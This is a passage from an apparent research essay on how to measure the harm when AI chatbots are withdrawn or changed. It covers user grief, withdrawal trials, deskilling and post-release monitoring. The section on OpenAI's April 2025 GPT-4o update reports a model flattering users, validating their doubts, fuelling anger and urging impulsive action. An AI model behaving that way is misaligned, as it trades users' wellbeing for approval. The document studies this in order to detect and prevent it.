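The differences in empathy were small enough to be due to chance, but the models handled risk differently. GPT-5-mini was better at noticing that someone was in danger, but more willing to give advice that, under the scoring rules, should come from professionals. The gaps were much larger in some conversations than on average. In a conversation with a 17-year-old who had a history of self-harm, GPT-4o averaged 3.6 for recognising the crisis in its second and third responses, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8. In a conversation about panic attacks, GPT-5-mini scored 7.6 for avoiding unsafe advice, compared with 9.7 for GPT-4o.

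Keeman and Keeman conclude that users mistook this change in caution for a loss of empathy. They also suggest that people remembered GPT-4o's best moments because it was less predictable. I think the experiment supports the narrower claim that the newer models still write sympathetic responses. All three models had a median empathy score of 9 out of 10, which left little room for a difference to appear. No human rated the responses, and the first author's company owns the scoring tool. The newest model they tested was a smaller version of GPT-5, accessed through OpenAI's API, whereas people who lost GPT-4o in August 2025 got GPT-5 inside ChatGPT.

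The scripted conversations also began with no history between user and chatbot. Some of the posters in Wu's study valued GPT-4o for the history they had built up with it, which a ten-message test cannot measure. The test also doesn't show whether users were distressed, because people can grieve for the old chatbot even if they are wrong about why the new one feels different.

### Asking users during a shutdown

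Jaime Banks, a communication researcher at Syracuse University, questioned users of the app Soulmate while they were losing their AI companions. The app closed in September 2023, and users learned of this a few days beforehand. According to Scientific American's *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?*, Banks saw them discussing the closure on an online forum, obtained ethics approval within about 24 hours and posted a request for participants there.

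Banks analysed written answers from 58 users. In Do and colleagues' summary, most described the closure as a complicated loss, both emotional and technical, and often as a death, and tried to recreate their companion on another platform. The users knew that the companion was not a person but said that their feelings about it were real. According to Syracuse University, a few were only disappointed, while others were deeply distraught. A study of posts under a protest hashtag would probably have missed the mildly disappointed users, and researchers using a classifier could not have asked users what they believed about their companion.

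The survey shares one weakness with the posts, because Banks recruited people through a forum and they chose whether to answer. Rose Guingrich, a psychology researcher at Princeton, told Scientific American that people who answer surveys about AI companions are self-selected in general. Banks also had no answers from before users heard the news, so the survey cannot measure how much anyone's wellbeing changed. Fifty-eight people are too few for precise percentages. If half of a random sample of that size said they were distraught, the 95% confidence interval would run from 37% to 63%.

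*AI Downtime as Digital Disruption* is a close reading of Reddit threads about the ChatGPT outage of December 2024. It describes how people coped and argues that emotional attachment, practical reliance and changed habits of thinking overlap. The paper is useful for deciding what to ask in a survey, but it cannot show how common each reaction was, since people who got on with something else had no reason to open a thread about the outage. The paper also concludes that dependency on AI is cyclical. Threads about a single outage are weak evidence for that, because a researcher would have to follow the same people through several outages to see a cycle.

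### Posts, surveys, usage logs and health records

| Source | What it shows | What it misses | Cost and privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public posts | Reactions in people's own words, with dates, from before and after the event | Everyone who does not post | Cheap and quick, but the writers never agreed to take part |
| Surveys and interviews | Feelings and reasons, including mild reactions | People who decline, and usually the time before the event | Slow to organise; participants consent, but the questions may upset them |
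| Usage logs | Who lost access, when, and whether they came back | How people felt, and what they did on other services | The company decides who sees them; reading conversations is very intrusive |
| Health records | Diagnoses, prescriptions and emergency visits | Distress that never reaches a doctor, and usually which chatbot someone used | Slow approval and highly sensitive data |

Researchers can study far more people through posts than by questioning them directly. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026) draws on more than 41,000 posts and comments from a forum for people with AI partners, but only 43 survey responses and 13 interviews.

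Smaller sources, such as interviews, can still change the conclusions drawn from posts. Yuan and colleagues found more signs of loneliness and suicidal thinking in the posts of people who had started using an AI companion. But when they interviewed users of AI companions, some described feeling understood and being able to practise social situations. The same person could experience both the harm and the benefits, and the posts alone would have shown mainly the harm.

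A company can use its logs to identify the people affected. For example, it can see who was still choosing GPT-4o in January 2026 and invite a random sample of them to a survey, including those who never post. Naito suggests inferring attachment from voluntary surveys and from signs such as sustained daily use and repeated returns after a retirement notice, so that nobody has to read conversations. But the usage signs are ambiguous, because someone who stops opening the app may be grieving, or may have found another chatbot or lost interest.

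Health records are the best source for the most serious outcomes, but those outcomes are rare. Suppose a removal affects 100,000 people, of whom 50 would normally visit an emergency department for self-harm in a given fortnight. A 10% increase would mean five more visits, but the number varies by about seven between fortnights by chance. Even with eight times as many users, the increase would be only about twice the usual variation. So a study of health records that finds no increase cannot rule out a rise as large as the one Do and colleagues estimated for suicidal posts.

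Posts raise privacy problems too, even though anyone can read them. Do and colleagues acknowledge that people who write in forums about grief or crisis may not expect researchers to analyse their words. They therefore worked with daily totals for whole forums and published no usernames. Wu also avoided quoting posts. Lai quotes many posts word for word, and a reader might find the account behind one by pasting it into a search engine.

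This caution conflicts with the best remedy for changing membership, which requires linking each person's posts over several months. A reasonable compromise is to replace usernames with random IDs before the analysis, delete the list matching usernames to IDs, and publish results only for groups. The text of a post can still identify its writer, so the researcher should also delete the posts once their coding is finished and checked.

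## Comparing with experiments that withdraw access on purpose

Because outages and product changes aren't designed as research, a study of one can always confuse its effects with those of some other event. An experiment that takes a service away from randomly chosen people largely avoids this problem, but it can only study people who agree to take part. If both kinds of study reach the same result, each makes up for the other's main weakness, but different results may mean that they measured different things.

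Facebook is one of the few products that researchers have studied through both natural and deliberate experiments. Braghieri and colleagues estimated that its arrival at US colleges worsened students' mental health, and later experiments found that people felt slightly better after leaving it. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) ran the largest of these experiments, reported in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, and also used its data to test weaker methods. Comparing heavier with lighter users, or the same users at different times, gave estimates that were biased in unpredictable directions and sometimes had the wrong sign.

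### What changes when the loss is planned

| | Outage, ban or removal | Withdrawal experiment | Likely consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Users have no say | Only volunteers take part | The experiment misses people who would refuse to stop |
| Payment | Usually none | Often $25 to $40 a week | Money may soften the loss |
| Warning | Often none | People know the start date | Volunteers can finish urgent work first |
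| Duration | Hours, weeks or for good | Days or weeks, with a known end | Volunteers can wait for access to return |
| Other people | Many lose access together | Friends and colleagues keep it | The loss per person may be larger or smaller |

The most important difference is probably that people in these experiments agree to lose access. When Zhao and colleagues screened 7,900 ChatGPT users for their experiment, 2,895 were willing to give up AI for $40 a week. METR's trouble recruiting developers suggests that the people who refuse often have the most to lose. Fewer than 1% of the people invited to the Facebook and Instagram experiments completed them, though mainly because few people click on research invitations.

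Volunteers also know they are in a study, and may report feeling better because they think the researchers expect it. To reduce this problem, Allcott and colleagues paid the comparison group to leave too, but for one week instead of six. Zhao and colleagues did the same, with one day instead of two weeks. Everyone then gives something up, but any effect that both groups feel at the start cancels out when the groups are compared.

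### Three findings that are often run together

The claim that people "can't cope without AI" can mean that they work more slowly without it, that they have become less skilled than people who never used it, or that they feel worse, and testing each of these requires a different comparison.

| Finding | Comparison it needs | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Slower or poorer work without the tool | The same kind of people working with and without AI | Strong for many tasks |
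| Skill below that of people who never had the tool | Former users and never-users, both working without AI | Fairly good for learners tested soon afterwards, weak for experienced workers |
| Lower wellbeing | Users who lose access and users who keep it | Weak; the main AI trial found no average fall |

Only the second finding shows dependence. Researchers can't detect it from an outage alone, but they can by giving AI to a random half of a group and then taking it away.

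### Work without the tool

Many trials have measured how much AI improves people's work. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, gave 1,174 adults in Argentina a business problem to diagnose and solve in writing. Access to an AI assistant raised scores by 1.24 standard deviations among people with less education and by 0.83 among those with more. The paper also cites a study of 5,172 customer-support agents and three field experiments with 4,867 software developers. With AI, the agents resolved 15% more issues an hour and the developers completed 26% more tasks.

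These figures are only a rough guide to how much people lose in an outage, because someone who has since reorganised their work around AI may lose more when it fails.

In a diary study by Oh and colleagues, ten participants, most of them students in South Korea, went four days without chatbots and made a diary entry when they felt the urge to use one, producing 200 entries in all. Participants often underestimated how long a task would take without AI. An English teacher became nervous when finding materials took much longer, and had to change her schedule or work overtime. Another participant avoided asking people for help for fear of seeming like a "finger prince", Korean slang for someone who bothers others with questions they could look up.

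The diaries show how work slows down, but not by how much, because nobody timed the tasks and there was no comparison group. All ten participants believed that chatbots had held back their skills. Oh and colleagues did not test this belief, and they interpret the difficulties as signs that people had adapted their work to AI rather than lost ability.

People who lose access to AI may work more slowly without working longer hours. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, people who gave up AI for two weeks did not spend significantly more time working than the comparison group. They may have finished less in the same time, but the researchers did not measure output.

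### Skill after practising with AI

Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known test of skill, with roughly 1,000 high-school students practising mathematics. According to *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did 48% better during practice than those without it, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without AI. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reports that a second version of the tool, which gave students structured support, largely avoided this harm.

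A result like this can occur without anyone getting worse at mathematics. If both groups start at 50 points and practice raises the group without AI to 60 while the AI group stays at 50, the AI group ends up 17% behind, although its members have lost no skill. This still counts as dependence, because they are worse off than if they had never used the tool, but the cause is missed learning rather than the decay of an old skill.

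*Faster Completion, Less Learning* is itself a natural experiment on the same question. It uses millions of answers from a commercial learning platform over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, and compares problems that differed in how easily students could have AI answer them and in whether someone was supervising. It concludes that AI reduced the time students spent on the problems and how much they learned. Studies of AI companions still lack this kind of agreement between methods.

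Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran the experiments that most closely resemble an outage, reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. They gave a random half of their participants a chatbot that already had the correct answers, removed it without warning after 10 to 15 minutes, and then set everyone the same three problems.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved: after AI / never had AI | Skipped: after AI / never had AI |
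|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, with a test beforehand | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first experiment exaggerates the harm. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems, but people in the AI group who could not do fractions could pass by copying answers. In all, exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people in the comparison group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, so the comparison group lost many more of its weakest members. In the second experiment, the researchers based exclusions on a test that everyone took before the AI appeared. The gap in correct answers shrank from 17 points to 6 (interval roughly 1 to 12), and the difference in skipping was no longer significant.

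In the second experiment, people who mostly asked the chatbot for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%. That fits the finding that a more structured tutor does less harm. But participants chose how to use the chatbot, and those who wanted only the answers may have been less motivated from the start.

Motivation may also explain part of the main result. Participants received the same pay however many problems they solved, so some may have stopped trying once the chatbot was gone. During an outage, workers giving up and workers being unable to do the task have much the same effect on an employer, but the two problems are likely to last for different lengths of time. Liu and colleagues tested people only in the minutes after the chatbot was removed. They cite a trial by Barcaui (2025) that found lasting losses among undergraduates after AI-assisted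 coursework.

Cruces and colleagues found no such harm. Right after the business task, everyone answered further questions without AI, and those who had used AI for the task did no worse than those who had not. Among less educated participants, those who had used AI did 0.17 standard deviations better. Participants could earn up to about $18 depending on how well they did, which gave them a reason to keep trying. The follow-up questions were also about the problem they had just solved, so anyone who had understood the AI's diagnosis could repeat it. Bastani and Liu tested people on new problems, which is a better test of skill. Cruces and colleagues do not present their follow-up as a general test of skill.

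Creative work may suffer less than learning does. In *When ChatGPT is gone*, a seven-day experiment by Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), 61 students thought of new uses for everyday objects and designed product features. Everyone worked alone on the first and seventh days, and 31 of them used ChatGPT on the five days in between. On day six, the ChatGPT group averaged 39.8 for the novelty of the uses they thought of, while the others averaged 14.8. On day seven, the averages were 17.6 and 13.0, a gap small enough to be due to chance.

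The students lost nearly all of their advantage but did not fall below people who had never had it. They had relied on ChatGPT but showed no measurable dependence, although with a sample of 61, only a gap of about 0.7 standard deviations or more could be reliably detected. Using ChatGPT may also have made their ideas more alike. After a month, the former users' ideas scored 0.39 on a measure of similarity in meaning, compared with 0.33 for the other group, though the two groups had been almost equal at the start.

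Together, these trials make it fairly likely that practising a new skill with a chatbot that supplies the answers leaves people less able to do the task alone. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* cites a similar finding that programmers learned less about an unfamiliar software library when they had AI. None of this shows that people forget what they already know.

### Experienced doctors

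The main evidence that experts lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 19 doctors at four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to highlight possible growths. After that, the centres used the software on some days but not others.

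The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The confidence interval for this fall of 6 percentage points was 1.6 to 10.5 points. The doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years' experience.

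But the study has no comparison group of centres that did not adopt AI, and other things changed at the same time. In January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which freed the centres to see more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that the doctors may have found less because they were busier or more tired, and doubts that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months.

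The patients were also slightly younger after AI was introduced, which should lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which should raise it. The detection rate fell by almost the same amount after adjustment for age and sex. This adjustment could not account for unrecorded differences, and the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients.

On days with AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, also lower than the 28.4% before AI arrived. If the software did no harm while it was running, about 3 points of the 6-point drop must have another cause, such as workload, different patients or chance. Alternatively, doctors may have become less attentive even with AI switched on.

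If the doctors did become dependent, comparing AI days with non-AI days would exaggerate the software's benefit, because the 3-point gap in favour of AI would come partly from doctors doing worse than usual without it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the same problem may have affected earlier trials of these tools.

A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before the AI period and 27.2% after it. The data are also consistent with a fall to about 23%, so they do not rule out a moderate loss.

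Both studies may be right, because Pedersen and colleagues tested doctors who had lost access to AI altogether, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. A doctor used to seeing growths highlighted may search less actively on a day without the software, then recover the habit once it has gone for good. The Norwegian result is also weak evidence about doctors who rely on AI, because the experienced doctors in that study had found no more growths with it than without it.

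Researchers also disagree about whether a real fall would be a problem. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may practise spotting growths less and focus more on other parts of the examination. They call this skill reallocation, and consider it unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when AI is missing or wrong. Budzyń and colleagues replied that they had designed their study only to generate hypotheses. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of deskilling. Loss of established skill is therefore a reasonable concern, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence for missed learning.

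### Wellbeing after leaving social media or AI

Of the three outcomes, only wellbeing has often improved when a product was removed. Allcott and Gentzkow (2025), in *Could a social media detox improve our well-being?*, describe two rounds of social media experiments. For the first, published in 2020, they and two colleagues recruited 1,661 Facebook users and paid a random group of them to leave Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Those who left became happier, less anxious and less depressed, but knew less about the news.

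The second round, before the 2020 presidential election, was roughly 20 times larger.

| Product removed | People assigned | Time away | Comparison group | Improvement in emotional state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 19,857 | 6 weeks | 1 week away | 0.060 standard deviations |
| Instagram | 15,585 | 6 weeks | 1 week away | 0.041 standard deviations |
| AI assistants | 625 | 2 weeks | 1 day away | No significant change |

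The Facebook effect has an interval of roughly 0.03 to 0.09 standard deviations. The effect would move a typical user from the 50th percentile to just above the 52nd, and is about a fifth of the average effect of psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy. The Instagram effect is less certain because it was no longer significant after Allcott and colleagues adjusted for the many outcomes they had tested. It was largest among women aged 18 to 24, at 0.11 standard deviations, but they had not planned that comparison in advance.

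People who left Facebook or Instagram mostly used other apps instead. Leaving Facebook reduced time on Facebook by 37 minutes a day but total app time by only 9 minutes, and leaving Instagram did not measurably change total app time. The experiments therefore measured the effect of replacing one app with others.

Zhao and colleagues made substitution harder by blocking 36 AI services in participants' browsers. Besides the fall in loneliness, people who gave up AI for two weeks reported more in-person contact, and their lead in daily social contact grew over that time. Some said they had asked family members or colleagues for help they would normally have got from AI.

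The experiment's main weakness is that 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group. Payment may be part of the reason, since the bonus for following the rules was $5.71 in the one-day group and $80 in the two-week group. If the people who left the one-day group were less lonely than those who stayed, the benefit of giving up AI would look too large. Correcting for the characteristics of those who dropped out gave similar results, but the correction could only account for characteristics the researchers had measured.

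### Why trials find relief when removals bring distress

The improvements in these experiments seem to conflict with the distress users expressed when companies changed Replika or withdrew GPT-4o. One obvious reason is that the products were different. Of the people who gave up AI assistants, 84% had used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, and only about 3% of the conversations they shared were about relationships or personal reflection. None of these experiments took a companion away from people who were attached to it. The Facebook users could also keep using Messenger and WhatsApp, and knew they would get their accounts back.

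The two kinds of study also include different people. Suppose 1,000 people lose a service, and 900 of them gain 1 point of wellbeing while the other 100 lose 6. The average rises by 0.3 points. If the 100 refuse to join an experiment, the experiment will find a rise of 1 point. If they write most of the posts in a forum, a study of the forum will find distress. Each result would be accurate for the people studied but not for all 1,000.

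Timing may matter as much. Allcott and colleagues surveyed people from six weeks after they had left and asked about their feelings over the past four weeks, so even the earliest answers covered only the third week onwards. The study of 19 companion disruptions by Do and colleagues ended after 14 days, so the two studies looked at separate stages of a loss. A short period of withdrawal followed by a small improvement would fit both. But timing cannot be the whole explanation, because Zhao and colleagues began surveying people within days and still found no average fall in emotional state.

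Volunteers also have less to be angry about, because they chose to stop, could change their minds, and were paid to stay away. The people who left Facebook for six weeks got $150, while the comparison group got $25, and the extra money may itself have improved the leavers' mood a little.

The type of product and the selection of participants are probably the most important of these reasons, though no experiment has separated them. The obvious test would be to pay users of AI companions to stop for a few weeks and survey them from the first day. Researchers would also need to record who refused and why.

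## Detecting harm from the next change to an AI product

A change to an AI product can harm people who keep full access to it. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. Researchers can study such a change with the same designs they use for removals. The company is even better placed to study it because it chooses when to release an update and who gets it first, so it can set up a comparison before the update harms anyone.

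### What OpenAI measured in April 2025

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, staff could see that the model was misbehaving. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives in every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

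The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the signal that had been limiting flattery.

Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests, safety tests and an A/B test, which gives a new version to some users and compares them with others. The A/B test measured ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and how much people used the chatbot. The results looked good, but no test before release specifically measured flattery. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

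The A/B test was well designed but measured the wrong outcomes. People often like flattering answers, so their ratings can rise while the advice gets worse. Ratings had also helped to train the model, which made them a poor check on that training. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Neither of OpenAI's accounts estimates how many people the update harmed.

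### How to analyse a change that switches on and off

The update came and went within a week, which makes it easier to study than a permanent change. As with the lifting of Italy's ban, the return to normal helps rule out a coincidence. OpenAI could have taken random samples of conversations, removed personal details, and asked readers who did not know the dates to count replies that endorsed a reckless plan, such as stopping prescribed medication without asking a doctor. These are invented results for three weekends:

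| | 12–13 April | 26–27 April (update live) | 3–4 May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies endorsing a reckless plan | 2.0% | 3.2% | 2.2% |

The estimated effect is 3.2 − 2.1 = 1.1 percentage points. The table leaves out 19–20 April because that was Easter weekend, when people may ask a chatbot about different things.

An hourly analysis would use more of the data:

Outcome(t) = usual(t) + β × Exposed(t) + error(t)

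Here usual(t) is the outcome's normal level for that hour of the week, Exposed(t) is the share of users who have the update, and β is the effect of giving it to everyone. If half the users have the update and the outcome is 0.55 points above normal, β is 1.1 points. The hours after the system prompt change need a separate term, because users then had the new model with different instructions. That term would also measure how much of the problem the prompt change fixed.

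Effects on users are harder to estimate this way than effects on replies. Someone who stopped taking medication on the Saturday would not necessarily start again when OpenAI restored the old model. Outcomes may never return to normal after a lasting harm like this, so the analysis has to rely on the change that followed the update's release. The update also became a popular subject on social media, so posts about ChatGPT from that week would partly reflect people's amusement at it.

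### A procedure for the next change

1. **Log every change.** Record what changed, when, and which users it reached, including changes to system prompts and safety filters. OpenAI did not announce the April update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle.
2. **Fix the outcomes and alarm levels before the release.** At least one outcome should be able to get worse while users' ratings improve.
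3. **Release the change in random stages.** For example, give it to 1% of users, then 10%, then half, and wait for results at each stage.
4. **Keep a holdout group.** Leave some randomly chosen users on the old version for months after everyone else has moved.
5. **Follow the people who leave.** Compare everyone who was due to get the new version with everyone who was not, whether or not they still use the product.
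6. **Publish every result.** Include the tests that found nothing.

The company should also decide beforehand what it will do if an alarm goes off. In *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a warning that led to little action at first. In autumn 2024, researchers from OpenAI and MIT analysed survey answers from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and ran a month-long study of 981 people. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Safety researchers suggested reminding people to take a break during very long sessions. Some staff thought the study was too small and poorly designed, and OpenAI set the idea aside for months.

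The staff had a point, since people who are already struggling may use a chatbot more. But evidence too weak to prove harm can still justify an experiment, and OpenAI could easily have tested a reminder by showing it to a random half of heavy users.

A company can detect harm that builds up over several updates by keeping a holdout group of users on the original version. In GPT-4o's first year, OpenAI released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness. Suppose each of five updates raises the share of users in distress by 0.3 percentage points, and the company can reliably detect only a rise of 0.5 points. Each update will pass when compared with the previous one, but the share in distress will rise by 1.5 points in total. Comparing updated users with the holdout group would reveal that rise.

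A harmful update can look safer than the version it replaced if a company studies only the people who keep using the app. Suppose 1,000 people get a new version and 1,000 keep the old one, and 50 in each group would normally be in distress. The new version raises that to 100, but 60 of the 100 stop using the app. Only 40 of the remaining 940 users are in distress, or 4.3%, compared with 5% in the other group. A company can avoid this mistake by asking a sample of users before the change for permission to contact them outside the app.

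Anyone who publishes a null result should state how large a harm the data can't rule out. If a company expects 200 crisis contacts in a week and counts 205, the 95% interval runs from a fall of about 11% to a rise of about 17%. Reporting only that the update had no significant effect would hide that range.

### How large a rise would show up

Suppose a chatbot has 10 million users, and 2 in every 100,000 contact a crisis service in an ordinary week. That gives 200 contacts a week. If the contacts are independent, the weekly count varies by chance with a standard deviation of √200, or about 14.

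A company that wants false alarms in only 2.5% of ordinary weeks can set its alarm about two standard deviations above normal, at 228 contacts. A rise of 28 in the average would set off that alarm only about half the time, because it brings the average up to the alarm level and the weekly count is as likely to fall below the average as above it. A rise must be about 2.8 standard deviations, or 40 contacts, to have an 80% chance of being detected in one week.

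If the update reaches everyone, 40 extra contacts means a 20% increase in the rate. But suppose it affects only 1% of users, perhaps those with a particular feature switched on. These 100,000 people would normally have 2 contacts a week, so to add 40 to the total they would need 42, or 21 times their usual number.

If the company can identify the affected users, it can count their contacts separately. A group that averages 2 contacts a week will have 6 or more in fewer than 2% of weeks, so 6 is a reasonable alarm level. If the true average rises to 8, the count will reach 6 in about 81% of weeks.

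| Who the update affects | Normal weekly count | Count needed for an 80% chance of detection | Increase among those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10 million users | 200 | 240 | 1.2 times |
| 1% of users, whom the company cannot identify | 200 | 240 | 21 times |
| 1% of users, counted separately | 2 | 8 | 4 times |

Knowing who received the change therefore makes the test about five times as sensitive in this example. Even so, a rise in crises of less than fourfold would probably go unnoticed that week, and a fourfold rise is already a disaster for the people involved. Counting for four weeks lowers the detectable increase to a little over twofold, but the harm continues while the count runs.

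The largest companies can detect much smaller increases. In 2025, OpenAI said ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. At the same invented rate, releasing an update to 1% of users first would cover 5 million people and about 100 expected crisis contacts a week, enough to detect a rise of about 28% in one week. If the update raised the rate by 30%, it would lead to 30 extra contacts in a week at that stage, compared with 3,000 if everyone had it.

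These figures assume that the weekly count varies only by chance, but exams, holidays and news stories also affect it. If such events add variation with a standard deviation of 20 to the count of 200, the detectable rise grows from 40 to about 69.

A holdout group experiences the same exams and news, so comparing with it cancels out much of that variation. However, a small holdout has few crises. If 10% of the 10 million users stay on the old version, they will have about 20 contacts a week, and one week's comparison can reliably detect only a rise of about 90%. After ten weeks, it can detect a rise of about 23%. The total count can detect a rise sooner but is more easily distorted by outside events, so it makes sense to use both.

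Checking the chatbot's replies can give a faster warning. If readers check 10,000 replies from each version and normally find that 2% endorse a reckless plan, they can reliably detect a rise to about 2.6%. A company could do this on the first day of a release, without waiting for anyone to act on the advice, though it would not learn whether anyone had.

### Repeated checking and false alarms

Suppose an alarm has a 2.5% chance of going off in an ordinary week. Over a year of weekly checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.975⁵², or about 73%. A company that tracks five outcomes, each with its own alarm, should expect six or seven false alarms a year. After investigating several of these, staff may not take the next alarm seriously.

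One remedy is to divide the permitted chance of a false alarm among the checks. To keep the chance of any false alarm on one outcome at 2.5% for the whole year, the company would raise the alarm level from 228 contacts to about 247. The smallest rise it could reliably detect would then grow from 40 contacts to about 59. A low alarm level is reasonable if an alarm only leads staff to read a sample of conversations, but a higher one may be better if it triggers an automatic rollback.

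Dividing the error requires a fixed number of checks. Some monitoring has no planned end, and for that researchers can use an *anytime-valid* test, which they may check as often as they like. One version works like a series of bets. The researcher starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets each day that the share of posts on some topic will be above a limit. Each result multiplies the stake by:

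1 + λ × (today's share − limit)

The researcher chooses λ, the size of the bet, before seeing the day's posts. If the true share is no higher than the limit, the stake does not grow on average, and the chance that it *ever* reaches 10 is at most 10%. The researcher can therefore raise an alarm at 10 without correcting for the number of checks.

### What PuLSE found on Reddit

Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, built a monitoring system called PuLSE based on this test. They used 137,154 posts written between December 2022 and November 2025 on Reddit's main ChatGPT forum. Software grouped the posts into recurring topics, and an AI model labelled which posts belonged to each.

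They first looked back over the whole period. The share of forum posts about attachment to the chatbot rose from 0.6% in January 2023 to a peak of 3.8% in April 2025. The share about using it for therapy or emotional support rose from 0.7% to 3.0% by November 2025. Both trends turned upwards around 13 May 2024, when OpenAI launched GPT-4o.

The timing suggests that GPT-4o contributed to the increase, but the method makes that timing look more exact than it is. Dai and colleagues allowed a trend to change direction only on the dates of 12 major releases, so a rise that began a few weeks later for another reason could still appear to start with GPT-4o. They also averaged the data over 30 days, which makes the start of the rise harder to date. The memory feature that OpenAI introduced in April 2024 is another possible cause. The researchers do not claim to have shown that GPT-4o caused the increase.

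These shares could also rise because people posted less about other things. Posts in which people shared their own projects fell from 4.2% to 1.7% of the forum, partly because of a new forum rule in mid-2024. That drop alone would raise every other topic's share by about 2.6%, far too little to explain a fourfold increase in posts about therapy.

The researchers then replayed the data as if PuLSE had been running at the time. Its earliest alarm for therapy posts came on 29 October 2024, six months before the flattering update. They had set the limit 5% above the topic's earlier share and the chance of a false alarm at 10%.

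That is promising, but the researchers already knew the topic would matter when they chose it, and 29 October is the earliest date from several versions of the test. When they used topics that the software had learned from the forum's first 16 weeks, no alarm went off, probably because early posts about therapy were too unlike later ones. OpenAI had also discussed emotional reliance as a risk in its August 2024 report on GPT-4o, so the alarm would have added evidence about a known concern.

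The 10% limit on false alarms covers all the monitored topics together, but only since the researchers last changed the list. If they restarted the tests after each of 12 releases, the chance of a false alarm could be 10% each time and up to about 72% over the whole period. The limit also covers only false alarms caused by chance. If a news story led more people to post about therapy, the alarm would correctly signal a change in the forum but could be misleading about users' wellbeing. The other limits of using posts as data still apply.

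PuLSE is also slow when a topic is rare. Suppose therapy posts make up 1% of a forum, which puts the limit at 1.05%, and their share then jumps to 2.5%. PuLSE allows a λ of at most 1, so the stake grows by about 1.45% a day and takes around 160 days to reach 10. That is fast enough to detect a years-long trend, but OpenAI withdrew its flattering update in less than a week.

### What companies, researchers and regulators can each do

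| | What they can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Assign versions at random, identify who received a change, reverse it within hours | They choose what to measure and what to publish |
| Outside researchers | Test the chatbot every day, follow a panel of consenting users, monitor public posts | They rarely know who received a change or when |
| Regulators | Require records and reports, compare companies, impose penalties | They often lack technical staff and receive information late |

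Outside researchers could probably have caught the April update within a day by putting the same 500 risky plans to ChatGPT every morning and counting how many it endorsed. If the usual figure were 10%, chance would move it by only 1 or 2 points, so a jump to 20% would be obvious. The test would miss problems that appear only in long relationships, and OpenAI found that ChatGPT's memory feature made the update's flattery worse in some cases. A panel of users who agreed to share their conversations would help detect these problems.

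Company records can also make a problem look smaller than it feels to users. An analysis by OpenAI's economists and colleagues found that only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages concerned companionship or social and emotional issues. But Dai and colleagues found that at least 30% of complaints in the forum during the week after GPT-5's release involved emotional support or attachment. Neither figure gives the share of users at risk, because the first is a share of messages and the second covers only people upset enough to post. Still, a company that tracked only what most messages were about would have little warning of the complaints.

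Checklists designed for removals can miss this kind of harm too. The April update rates low for disrupting relationships on the risk factors that Do and colleagues used. It also rates low for affecting vulnerable people, because OpenAI had not aimed it at a vulnerable group. A company therefore needs to ask separately what the new version might encourage people to do.

### What the law requires

The strongest new powers for outside researchers come from the EU's Digital Services Act. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine and Reddit a very large online platform. Both had reported at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and must comply with the stricter rules by January 2027, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026). As of early December 2026, those rules did not yet apply to either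 service.

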